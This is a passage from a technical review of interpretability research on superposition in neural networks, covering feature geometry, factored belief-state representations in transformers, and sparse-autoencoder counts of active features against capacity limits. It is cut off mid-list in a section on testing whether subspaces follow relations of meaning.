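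This extends to many features. If the data vary along only d independent directions, a linear autoencoder with d dimensions can rebuild the data exactly. Apart from a constant that the bias supplies, feature i then contributes the fraction |w_i|² of its own reading, and interference contributes the remaining 1 − |w_i|². The squared lengths of all the feature directions add up to d. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared length is 0.1, so interference would supply nine-tenths of a typical word's reading. If the model instead stored each word along a direction of length 1 and filtered out the interference, the squared lengths would add up to about 10,000 rather than 1,000.

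Real text fits this description only approximately, but the trained networks clearly used the effect. In one of them, "Christmas" on its own produced an output of about 0.2, and context improved its reconstruction in 81% of the held-out samples that contained it. The network could barely recover "Beatles" or the band members' surnames in isolation, but in context it recovered more than half of their variance. The months formed a circle in calendar order, with no two perpendicular, yet a linear decoder recovered 98% of their variance.

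This seems to contradict Huang and Hahn, who argue that features that often occur together should become perpendicular. However, features can occur together often without doing so more often than chance. Huang and Hahn's two groups are both active on 56% of inputs, but independently. A feature in one group therefore carries no information about which feature is active in the other, and any overlap between the groups adds only noise. Overlap between "December" and "Christmas" can help because "December" carries information about "Christmas".

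Elhage and colleagues' correlated features fall between these cases. They always appear together but take independent values, so merging them loses the difference between those values, whereas on/off features that always appear together have identical values and can be merged without loss.

### When separate directions return

Prieto and colleagues find that helpful interference is most prominent when the network has few dimensions for its features, or when training uses weight decay. In one synthetic test, the features were 12 "months", and neighbouring months tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle, as a linear network did. With six to ten, it stored them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used the ReLU to filter out interference. With 12, each month had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

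When trained on real text, the networks grouped words by topic at 200 dimensions. The grouping weakened at 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored it. As the number of dimensions grew, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while those for the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still lay along an ordered curve. A layer of a given width can therefore use shared directions for some features and nearly separate ones for others.

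Longer chunks of text contain more distinct words, so k is higher. By the formula √(k/d), this should increase the noise, but a linear decoder recovered a larger share of what the network could rebuild. Longer chunks have more predictable combinations of words, and fewer principal components can describe them. The capacity formulas assume that the directions are independent of which features occur together, but here training arranged the directions to match those co-occurrences.

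A network can arrange features sensibly without storing them accurately. At 200 dimensions, words for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate clusters within a larger science cluster, even though the network reconstructed many of the words poorly. It preserved the topic but lost much of the information about which words were present. So clusters of directions in a language model aren't evidence that the layer can hold all the clustered features separately.

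### Finding the groups from the directions alone

In Huang and Hahn's experiment, the blocks are visible in WᵀW because the table lists the features group by group. If someone shuffled the list, the zeros would scatter. Ivanov and colleagues therefore study a d × d matrix called the frame operator,

F = WWᵀ = Σ_i w_i w_iᵀ

which is the same in whatever order one lists the features. For the game example, F is diagonal with entries 3/2, 3/2 and 2. Any vector in the plane of the throws is multiplied by 3/2, and any vector along the coin axis by 2. These multipliers are F's eigenvalues, and the plane and the axis are its eigenspaces, the subspaces in which F only rescales vectors. For directions of length 1 that spread evenly over an eigenspace, the eigenvalue is the number of features per dimension.

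F is symmetric, so eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are orthogonal. Because interference is an inner product, two features can interfere only through components in the same eigenspace. This follows from linear algebra alone and holds for any set of directions, including those of a language model if someone knew them.

The stronger results need an assumption that Ivanov and colleagues call capacity saturation, which means that the fractions D_i add up to the full number of dimensions. Under this assumption, each feature must lie entirely within one eigenspace. The proof compares D_i with another measure of how much of the space a feature uses, its leverage score, for directions that span all d dimensions:

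1. The leverage scores, w_iᵀF⁻¹w_i, always add up to d.
2. D_i is never larger than feature i's leverage score, and the two are equal only if w_i lies in a single eigenspace.
3. If the D_i also add up to d, every feature must have equality, so each one lies in a single eigenspace.

The features in each eigenspace then form a tight frame, meaning that they spread evenly over its dimensions. The tilted coin from the first section is not saturated. Its five fractions add up to 2.43 instead of 3, and most of its features have components in more than one eigenspace.

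Ivanov and colleagues tested whether training leads to saturation, using 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and a range of sparsity levels. The fractions added up to nearly d in every network. The small departures occurred at high sparsity, where some features spread across several eigenspaces. The result is therefore weaker when features are sparse, which is when superposition matters most. Ivanov and colleagues have verified saturation only in toy models, and they note that nobody has directly measured whether features in larger models lie in single eigenspaces.

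Even exact saturation would not distinguish blocks from a shared space. Fifty features can fill 25 dimensions as 25 orthogonal blocks, with an opposite pair on each axis. They can also fill the same dimensions as one shared space, using the 50 directions described earlier in which every pair overlaps by exactly 1/7. In both layouts, the frame operator F doubles every vector, so it has a single eigenspace, and D is 1/2 for every feature.

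Telling them apart requires going back to the inner products between features. Ivanov and colleagues do this in a second step, comparing the table of inner products within each eigenspace with a catalogue of symmetric arrangements.

### What the experimenter puts in

These networks are nearly identical, and the differences in their geometry come mostly from the data and the number of dimensions. Exclusive groups of features gave blocks, correlated sets gave an octahedron, and months that co-occur with their neighbours gave a circle. Such experiments can show which arrangement suits a given set of statistics, but because the experimenter chose those statistics, they can't show which ones the features of a language model have.

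Huang and Hahn defend their choice with examples such as the previous token. These make it plausible that exclusive groups are common, but don't show what share of a model's features belong to one, or how independent the groups are. Prieto and colleagues measured their statistics, but for words in long chunks of text. A residual stream vector represents a single token position, where the statistics can be completely different. For example, the current token can't be both "January" and "February", so these features are exclusive at one position, but the two words occur together more often than chance in a chunk of 20 paragraphs. If a model represents both the current token and the topics of the surrounding text, it may be useful to arrange the same words in two different ways.

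The task can also create geometry that the data don't contain. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to name the compass direction from one American city to another. They used 1,000 cities, and no pair occurred twice, so the data had no co-occurrence patterns for the network to copy. The network still arranged the cities as a map, and a linear probe explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on. Keeping only the directions that encode the coordinates, and replacing the rest of the space with its average, reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%. Removing the coordinate directions instead reduced it to 22%.

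The map exists because the network computes with latitude and longitude, whereas the circle of months came from compressing words that co-occur. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement of features found in a larger model matches which features are active together. A match would point to superposition of correlated features, while a clear structure without a match would point to quantities the model uses in a calculation.

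## Transformers trained on data made of independent parts

The toy autoencoders received their features directly, whereas a language model receives only tokens and has to infer whatever hidden facts help it predict the next one. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder case with training data generated by five hidden processes running side by side. Every token combines one symbol from each process, and nothing marks which part of a token came from which process. Because the researchers designed the processes, they could calculate what an ideal predictor must track and then look for it in the residual stream.

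### What a predictor has to track

Three of the five processes are hidden Markov models. Such a model is in one of a few states, which the observer can't see. At each step it randomly stays in its current state or moves to another, and emits a symbol whose probability depends on the state. The model in this experiment, Mess3, has three states and three symbols. It stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol that matches its state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2.

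The observer's best summary of the past is a belief vector, which lists the probability of each hidden state. It starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a first symbol 0 changes it to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The process may change state before it emits another symbol, so the belief becomes less certain, at (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). A second 0 would then raise the probability of the first state to 0.73, while a 1 would change the belief to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

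The three probabilities add up to 1, so the belief can vary in only two dimensions and can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Shai, Marzen and colleagues had already found in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) that transformers trained on one such process represent its beliefs linearly.

The other two processes, called Bloch Walks, emit four symbols each. No finite list of hidden states can describe them, but a single quantum bit can simulate them. An observer must again track a point in two dimensions, this time in a disc.

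### One large belief or five small ones

A network could track all five processes together, with a probability for every combination of hidden states. Five three-state processes have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The probabilities add up to 1, which leaves 242 dimensions. This is the joint representation, and each further process multiplies its size by about three. The factored representation instead keeps a separate belief for each process, in its own subspace. It needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, and each further process adds two. (The Bloch Walks have no such states, but their vectors have three entries with one fixed, so the same counts apply.)

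When the processes are independent, the separate beliefs about each one contain all the information in the joint belief. Suppose there are two processes with two states each, and the observer assigns probability 0.9 to the first state of one and 0.8 to the first state of the other. Multiplying the probabilities for each pair of states gives the four joint probabilities, 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. When a new token arrives, the observer multiplies each belief by the token's evidence about that process, so the joint belief remains a product.

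The two representations therefore contain the same information, but the joint form spreads it across more dimensions. In the joint version of the small example, the possible beliefs form a curved two-dimensional surface that bends through three dimensions. With five processes, they form a ten-dimensional surface that bends through 242 dimensions. Principal component analysis can tell the two forms apart because it counts the flat dimensions that a surface passes through. Capturing 95% of the variance takes 10 dimensions in the factored form and about 135 in the joint form.

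### Tokens that hide five symbols

Three processes with three symbols and two with four give 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each gets its own token, and a start marker brings the vocabulary to 433. One way to number them is

token = z₁ + 3z₂ + 9z₃ + 27z₄ + 108z₅

where z₁ to z₅ are the five hidden symbols, or sub-tokens. The sub-tokens (2, 0, 1, 3, 2) make token 308, and changing only the last one to 1 makes token 200. To the network these are unrelated labels. It can discover what they share only from the way tokens follow one another.

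The main network was a transformer with four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, trained on sequences of eight tokens. The joint form does not fit in 120 dimensions, even at the 95% level, so finding the factored form there is only weak evidence that training favors it. The control with a 480-dimensional stream is more informative because it could hold all 242 dimensions of the joint form, and it gave similar results. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens also gave similar results.

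To find the subspace that belongs to one process, Shai and colleagues used a procedure they call vary-one:

1. Fix the sub-token sequences of the other four processes.
2. Run the network on many inputs in which only the chosen process's sub-tokens vary.
3. Subtract the average activation, which removes what the four fixed processes contribute.
4. Repeat for many fixed settings, pool the results and take the principal components.

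The leading components form the candidate subspace for that process.

### Eleven dimensions

Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to capture 95% of the activations' variance. That number fell below ten early in training, then settled at 11, close to the factored prediction of 10 and far below 135. A linear map recovered all five beliefs accurately, and the first two components from the vary-one procedure recovered most of each belief's geometry.

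The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors before the first layer, had also become factored. It had about 12 non-negligible singular values. Telling three symbols apart takes two dimensions and telling four apart takes three, so three sets of three sub-tokens and two sets of four need 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions.

The subspaces were nearly, but not completely, separate. At the 95% level, the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while the pooled vary-one data needed only 12. The two Bloch Walks accounted for much of the 14, with about four dimensions each instead of the two that the theory gives.

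This comparison tests whether the subspaces share any direction, although Shai and colleagues treat it as a test of orthogonality, a stronger condition. Dimensions add up whenever subspaces share no direction, even if they are not perpendicular, as with the game plane and the tilted coin axis.

The second measure does depend on angles. It is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between two subspaces, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. For the leading two components, it started high and fell markedly during training in all ten pairs of processes, so training clearly brought the subspaces closer to perpendicular. It is harder to establish whether they became exactly perpendicular, because even two random planes in 120 dimensions score only about 0.017 (2/120).

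We would also expect few dimensions at this point in the network, whatever happens earlier. The measurements come from the end of the last layer, where only a normalisation step and a linear map remain before the network's scores for the next token. Those scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to an additive constant. For independent processes, the probability of a token is the product of five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms, which the final linear map can add together. Representing the logarithms exactly takes up to 12 dimensions, by the same count as for the embedding, and the pooled data also needed 12.

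The last layer may therefore be factored because its output must be factored. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that in their data each belief corresponds one-to-one to the probabilities of the next sub-token, so the experiment can't distinguish tracking a hidden state from preparing the next prediction. Processes in which hidden states matter only several tokens later would be a better test.

### Dependence and noise

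The factored form doesn't require the processes to be independent. In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the sub-token of one process selected the parameters of the next. The beliefs still separate, because each token reveals all five sub-tokens, so an observer can update each belief on its own. The trained network again needed about ten dimensions. The vary-one procedure isn't suitable here, because one can't vary a link in the chain while holding the rest fixed. The evidence is therefore the dimension count and the linear recovery of the beliefs.

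The third experiment deliberately broke the separation by replacing each token, with probability ε, with a random one. The observer then doesn't know whether a given token is evidence about all five processes or about none, so its beliefs about them are no longer independent. In a smaller example, two processes each have two equally likely states and emit the symbol matching their state 90% of the time, and random tokens replace half of all tokens. After the token (0, 0), the joint beliefs compare with the product of the separate beliefs as follows.

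| Hidden states | True joint belief | Product of separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Each separate belief gives state 0 a probability of 0.7, but the two states agree more often than they would if they were independent. A network that stores only the separate beliefs loses this correlation and predicts slightly worse.

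Shai and colleagues trained networks at eight values of ε from 0 to 0.5. All of them fell to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. Networks trained with ε up to 0.05 stayed close to the factored form. Those trained with ε of 0.1 or more gradually used more dimensions and improved their predictions, but even at 0.5 the spread of variance looked more like the factored form than the joint one.

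The paper concludes that transformers are biased towards factoring, since the networks learned the factored form first even where it made their predictions less accurate. The order of events is consistent with such a bias, but it also has a simpler possible explanation. Most of the predictable structure in the data comes from the separate processes, and the correlations that noise creates are a small correction, so a network that learns the largest patterns first would behave the same way. Any network whose activations collapse and then expand must also pass through ten dimensions at some point, so the stronger evidence is that these networks stayed there for a while before expanding.

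### Other networks and interacting processes

Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward, factored less sharply. A plain recurrent network with a 32-dimensional memory needed about 10 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance. With a 64-dimensional memory it needed about 16, and the variance no longer dropped off clearly after the tenth. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, already showed this smoother pattern at 32 dimensions. A plain network with 256 dimensions had enough room for the joint form, but its representation was still closer to the factored form. Every network's internal state mapped linearly to each of the five beliefs.

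*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to processes that influence one another in a loop. In one test, several simulated agents play a game of telephone, each passing its output to the next. For N agents, an observer needs 8N dimensions in the factored form and 9ᴺ − 1 in the joint form. With three, four and five agents, the joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components to capture 95% of their variance. The transformers stayed within one component of the factored prediction, which was 2.5 to 11 times smaller than the joint one. Changing the width of the residual stream from 60 to 240 made little difference.

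They also did the kind of subspace patching described in the first section. In a loop of two agents, they replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different token sequence and left the belief about the other unchanged. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited prediction and the ideal prediction for the patched beliefs. This is evidence that the network uses the separate beliefs, which can't be shown by counting dimensions. However, such edits did not work well for some other processes.

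Hiding one agent's tokens from the observer undid the separation, and the ideal belief then needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. Networks trained on the reduced data needed 27 dimensions on average, compared with 16 for networks trained on the full data, and they needed more in all ten comparisons. The theory correctly predicted this increase but predicted the number of dimensions only roughly, since the full-data networks used twice the predicted 8.

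Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in a loop, so having parts is a matter of degree. A division is useful if it makes the parts small, and the same process can be divided in several ways.

### When every part is active

In these experiments, unlike in sparse coding, the network represents a current belief about every process on every input, so simultaneous activity is as high as it can be. This takes two dimensions per process. At that rate, 4,096 dimensions would hold 2,048 three-state variables and no other features, with exact, graded probabilities for all of them at once. The shared space stored a million features, but it allowed only about 37 to be active at once and could barely represent graded values for them.

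The hidden states also complicate the idea of an exclusive group. A process is in only one state at a time, like a player choosing rock, paper or scissors, but the observer's belief can give all three states a non-zero value. If the three states lie along the 120° directions of the game plane and the belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the reading for the first state is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4. Because the probabilities add up to 1, every reading equals (3p − 1)/2, so p = 0.6 can be recovered exactly. Three active features therefore fit in a plane without error. A winner-take-all decoder would report only the first state and discard the uncertainty, which the predictor needs. If language models track hidden states in this way, features that are exclusive in the world needn't be exclusive in the activations. This might also explain why some entries in sparse autoencoders are active on a large share of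 inputs, as Shai and colleagues suggest.

The variables in these experiments needed only 10 of the residual stream's 120 dimensions, so the networks could store them all without overlap. The results are therefore little evidence of how a model would arrange 10,000 groups. The processes were also independent or nearly so, which left little or no benefit from the helpful interference that Prieto and colleagues found between words that predict one another. Training also used no weight decay, which had favoured shared directions in Prieto and colleagues' networks.

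A language model probably falls between the two cases, because most hidden variables don't matter to most texts. For example, whose move it is in a chess game is irrelevant to a recipe. A belief that stays at its default adds only a constant to the activation vector. Such variables would be sparse, so their subspaces could overlap. Dimension counts might also miss them, since Ehrlich and colleagues warn that counts based on variance can't reveal features in superposition.

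### Hidden states in language models

Researchers have only partly tested whether pretrained models keep several beliefs in separate subspaces, and the question is still open. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models on sequences of 20,000 letters from hidden Markov models, which were selected because the language models could predict them well. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. Patching in other beliefs changed the predictions as the theory required.

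For Mess3, the beliefs and the next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other, so linear probes cannot be used to determine which one a model represents. Three other families of processes do not have this problem, and for those, the activations contained information about hidden states beyond the next-symbol probabilities. This partly answers the objection about the last layer, but each prompt came from a single process, so the experiments could not test how several beliefs are arranged.

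Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, objects that in the work of Shai and colleagues the hidden processes determine the whole language. He had a language model write ordinary text while he steered it along one of eight directions, switching between neighbours on a ring. This setup again has a single hidden variable, the current direction. He then trained a small transformer on the text, and a linear probe recovered the ideal belief about the current direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network trained on text with the same eight directions but no ring reached 0.41, so most of the score came from recognising the directions and only a little from tracking how they follow one another.

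In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for several subspaces at once. He grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by the subspaces they span, then looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape. On a small transformer trained on five hidden processes with 432 tokens, the method found all five without labels, with a mean R² of 0.61. On Gemma-2-9B, it found 13 candidate groups. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single dictionary entry on at least one of two sets of samples. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Steering did a poor job of distinguishing the real groups from the random ones. Only one group, which seems to track grammatical person, did well on both tests, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

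## How many features language models store and how many are active at once

Applying the limit k < d/(8 ln m) to a language model requires the layer width d, the number of features m that the layer stores, and the number k that are active on one token. The width is public for open models, but nobody has an independent count of m or k. Researchers instead use figures from sparse autoencoders, with the dictionary size as m and the average number of active entries per token as k.

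### Published dictionaries and the limit

Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, is an early large case. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on its middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Anthropic has not published the layer's width, d, so we can only solve the formula for it. With 300 active entries, the formula requires about 33,000 dimensions for the smallest dictionary and 42,000 for the largest. Both are at least six times the width of any model in the table below.

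Open models allow a direct comparison. The GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 rows are from Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The row with 87 active entries is from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and the remaining rows are from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

| Model | Width d | Dictionary size m | Active entries k | Limit on k | Reconstruction |
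|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 3,072 | 64 | 12 | 0.4% of variance unexplained |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 38 | 30 | Error of 0.226 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 76 | 30 | Error of 0.186 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 14,336 | 64 | 47 | 0.04% of variance unexplained |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 | 25 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 | 46 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 87 | 46 | 98.9% of prediction loss recovered |
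| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 | 57 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 131,072 | 100 | 22 | – |

For Qwen3-8B, the natural logarithm of 65,536 is 11.09, so the limit is 4,096/(8 × 11.09), or 46. For GPT-2, it is 768/(8 × 8.03), or 12. Only the Qwen3.5-27B dictionary with 50 active entries is below its limit. The others have between 1.08 and 5 times as many active entries as their limits allow.

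The limit is soft, so exceeding it slightly does little harm. The closer bell-curve calculation gives 0.2 false readings per token for random directions in Qwen3-8B with 50 active features, and 45 with 100. In GPT-2, 64 active features would produce about 125 false readings, nearly two for every real one.

The larger excesses don't rule out a shared space, though. The formula assumes random directions, equal values and a readout along each feature's own direction. But an autoencoder learns its readouts separately from the feature directions, and training may arrange those directions to suit the data. Sparse optimisation would also need far fewer dimensions. Ignoring constants, it would need k ln(m/k), which is about 250 for GPT-2, well below the model's 768 dimensions.

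### Why a good fit would prove little

In the most common design, the analyst chooses k, the number of dictionary entries that stay active. Qwen-Scope offers k = 50 and k = 100 for the same layers of most of its models. If a layer had exactly 40 features active on every token and the dictionary contained all of them, the error would fall to nearly zero at k = 40 and then stop changing. In the Gemma figures, the error falls gradually instead. Doubling k reduces it by less than a fifth, which doesn't identify either value as the number of features active in the model.

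The analyst also chooses m, and many entries may be dead, meaning they are never active. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) finds that 77.4% of entries are dead in a standard dictionary of 65,536 entries for Qwen3-8B. Tripling the dictionary raised that share to 89.4%, so the number of live entries grew only from about 14,800 to 20,800. The Qwen Team trained dictionaries of the same size for the same model but added a loss term that discourages dead entries, and it reports a negligible number of them in almost all its dictionaries.

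In Claude 3 Sonnet, the number of live entries rose from about 1.0 million to 2.7 million and then 11.7 million as the dictionary grew, with no sign of levelling off at a total for the model. Errors in m affect the limit much less than errors in k. For Qwen3-8B, using an m of 14,800 instead of 65,536 raises the limit only from 46 to 53.

Dictionary entries may not correspond to single features, either. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 entries for Qwen3-1.7B and describes the larger one's decomposition as more fragmented. If a dictionary splits each of 30 active features into two entries that are active together, the measured k is 60. If the two entries are never active together, as when each covers a short arc of a helix, k stays at 30 but m grows. Merging features into one entry has the opposite effect.

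Retraining a dictionary from a different random start also changes its entries. Delisle and Tan found that, in five models, only 47–63% of entries had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in the retrained dictionary.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A low reconstruction error can be misleading because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. They can put almost all of a layer's variance along one direction, so a dictionary that reconstructs this direction well gets a good score even if it reconstructs the rest badly. The dictionaries for Qwen2.5-7B leave 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. For GPT-2, the figures are 0.4% and about 14%.

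The dominant direction also inflates k, because a single strong quantity can count as several active features. Delisle and Tan show that autoencoders often rebuild this direction from several entries that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Each of their ten dictionaries had between 38 and 106 such entries, about 1% of those in use, and the entries differed between training runs.

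The unexplained part could contain many more active features. Suppose 100 active features of value 1, with nearly perpendicular directions, explain 80% of a vector's squared length. The remaining 20% could come from 25 more features of value 1 or from 2,500 of value 0.1. Both sets would add the same amount of noise to readings of other features, because that noise depends on the sum of the squared values. But k, the number of active features, would be 125 with the first set and 2,600 with the second.

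The count k also leaves out differences in strength. If 50 active features have the value 1 and another 50 have the value 0.2, together they make as much noise as 52 features of value 1, so the strong ones would be nearly readable in Qwen3-8B. Reading the weak ones with a threshold at half their value would be as hard as reading features when 1,300 of equal strength are active.

Even a low error throughout the space would not show that the entries are the model's features. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values do almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

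### Entries that are active on much of the text

The formula treats all features as equally rare. If 76 of a dictionary's 16,384 entries are active at once and all are used equally often, each is active on about 0.5% of tokens. Real dictionaries also contain dense entries, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines as those active on more than 10% of tokens. The paper's figures for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B imply about 105 dense entries, which together add more than ten active entries to the average token.

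Sun and colleagues tested whether dense entries are by-products of training the autoencoder. They removed the subspace spanned by one dictionary's dense entries from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new dictionary had very few dense entries. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse entries, dense entries formed again. Dense entries therefore come from a particular part of the model's activation space.

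Many dense entries come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An autoencoder's values can't be negative, so it needs two entries to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of information that dense entries represent:

- the token's position in its sentence, paragraph or context
- whether the token is a meaningful word, such as a noun or verb, or a function word
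- how uncertain the model is about the next token
- the first letter of the next token, in the last layer.

Some pairs in the middle layers seem to change their meaning with the text. One pair separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along several such pairs moved the model's text towards the idea the direction had represented in that document. When an AI judge compared the results with examples from other documents, it usually couldn't tell which side of the pair they matched. If this interpretation is right, one direction can represent many features, and a count of dictionary entries would miss most of them.

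Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense entries and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also warn that because dense entries are often active together, they may span the right subspace without matching the model's directions within it.

Features that are active on nearly every input are good candidates for a block of their own. Suppose 100 dense entries form 50 opposite pairs, with one entry in each pair active at value 1 on every token. Those 50 active entries alone would exceed Gemma-2-2B's limit of 29.7. Reserving 50 of the model's 2,304 dimensions for them would reduce the limit for all other features only slightly, to 29.0.

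The saving doesn't show that models use such a block, because sparse features can extend into the dense subspace without harm as long as their readouts are perpendicular to it. The experiment that removed the subspace can't distinguish these cases. That would require measuring how much of each sparse feature's direction and readout lies inside the dense subspace.

### Measures that don't depend on counting active entries

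Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, replace the size of the dictionary with a count that gives little weight to entries the model hardly uses. Let p_i be entry i's share of all activation, summed over every entry and input. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy,

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

so 100 entries with equal shares count as 100. Dividing by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the known amount in toy models. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, it peaked in the early feed-forward layers and then declined.

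Bereska and colleagues interpret the count as the smallest number of neurons that could hold the features without interference, but a dense entry can make this number too low. With 1,000 sparse entries that have equal shares of activation, the count is 1,000. Adding one dense entry that takes half of all activation lowers the count to 63, even though storing all 1,001 features along perpendicular directions would take 1,001 dimensions. The count is more useful as a measure of how evenly activity is spread over the dictionary.

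The effective number of features also can't distinguish a shared space from blocks, because it pools all inputs before computing the shares. Suppose features 1 and 2 are active together on half of the inputs, and features 3 and 4 on the other half. The effective number is four, and it would still be four if 1 were paired with 3 and 2 with 4. But if one block holds features 1 and 2 and another holds 3 and 4, the first pairing activates two features in one block on each input, while the second activates one in each block.

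Another approach looks only at the directions. Earlier sections gave the smallest possible average squared overlap between m directions in d dimensions, and some researchers have taken a value close to this minimum as a sign that training found an efficient arrangement. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that random directions come just as close. They measure the interference that remains with the best linear readouts, relative to the theoretical minimum:

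R = d/(m(m − d)) × (Σ 1/h_i − m)

Here h_i is the leverage score introduced earlier, which measures how much of the space feature i uses. R equals 1 exactly when all the scores are equal.

Random directions gave R between 1.0000 and 1.0005. Forty trained matrices, 24 from autoencoders and 16 from a language model's feed-forward layers, gave values between 1.0055 and 1.2018, so their directions interfere more than random ones do. To check whether fitting an autoencoder causes the extra interference, Borobia and colleagues compared dictionaries for a small language model with dictionaries for a randomly initialised copy of it. R was only 1.0038 to 1.0065 for the random copy, and it was higher for the trained model in all ten layers. The extra interference therefore comes from what the model learned, at least in this one pair. However, dead entries also affect R, because R is calculated from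 every direction in the dictionary.

R can't be used to identify the layout either. Random directions in equal orthogonal blocks have nearly equal leverage scores, as they do in a shared space, so R is close to 1 in both. Orthogonal blocks and overlapping subspaces can even have exactly the same R. With rock, paper, scissors and the two sides of a coin as features, the scores are 2/3 for each throw and 1/2 for each side, which gives R = 1.05. Tilting the coin axis so that it overlaps the plane of the throws leaves all five scores unchanged, because invertible linear maps don't affect leverage scores.

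In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treat each vocabulary token as a feature, rather than using autoencoders to find features. They take each token's direction from the output matrix, which turns the final residual stream vector into scores for the next token. In four families of open models, the average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. In their toy models, reconstruction error also fell like 1/d when all features were in superposition and their frequencies were not too unequal. The part of the language models' loss that depends on size fell at a similar rate, as d to the power −0.91. Liu and colleagues conclude that superposition helps explain why wider models make better predictions, although this requires the losses from the layers' processing to shrink at a similar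 rate.

Features confined to separate blocks can have the same average squared overlap, 1/d, as features spread across one shared space of d dimensions. If 4,096 dimensions are divided into 256 blocks of 16, with random feature directions within each block, one pair of features in 256 shares a block and has an average squared overlap of 1/16. All other pairs have zero overlap, so the overall average is 1/4,096. Telling the two arrangements apart would require the full distribution of overlaps.

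The scaling results don't constrain k either. In the toy models, raising the average number of active features increased the error roughly in proportion but didn't change how the error depended on d. Tokens are also an unusual set of features, since only one of them can come next.

### The missing measurement

These measures don't cover how the features active on a single input are distributed among groups. That distribution doesn't affect the noise in a shared space, but blocks help a simple decoder only if two features in the same block are rarely active together.

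Researchers could measure this by grouping a dictionary's entries by direction and counting, for each token, the pairs of active entries that share a group. If 64 active entries fell at random into 256 equal groups, there would be about eight such pairs per token. There would be none if entries in the same group were never active together, and many more than eight if they tended to be active together. For real data, the random baseline should preserve how often each entry is active, since the most frequently active entries would otherwise dominate the count. Features also differ in strength, so the sum of squared values within each group would predict interference better than the number of pairs.

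A low count of active features would establish blocks only if features also overlapped heavily within groups and almost not at all between them, because groups of mutually exclusive features can also share every dimension. A high count would be strong evidence against small blocks with one active feature each.

The autoencoder could also create the result by splitting one helix into many arcs, which produces a group of mutually exclusive dictionary entries where the model has only a single feature. Repeating the count with dictionaries of several sizes would help detect this, since exclusivity due to splitting should increase as the dictionary grows.

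## Whether subspaces follow relations of meaning

Groups of features in a language model may follow meaning, with one subspace for the days of the week, another for animals and a third for colours. A useful test of this idea has to find structure that unrelated words lack, because any seven directions span some subspace, and in thousands of dimensions almost any two small subspaces are nearly perpendicular.

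### A test in six steps

Take the days of the week in GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

1. Choose the relation and a control set. A good control is seven words of similar length, frequency and grammar with no such relation between them.
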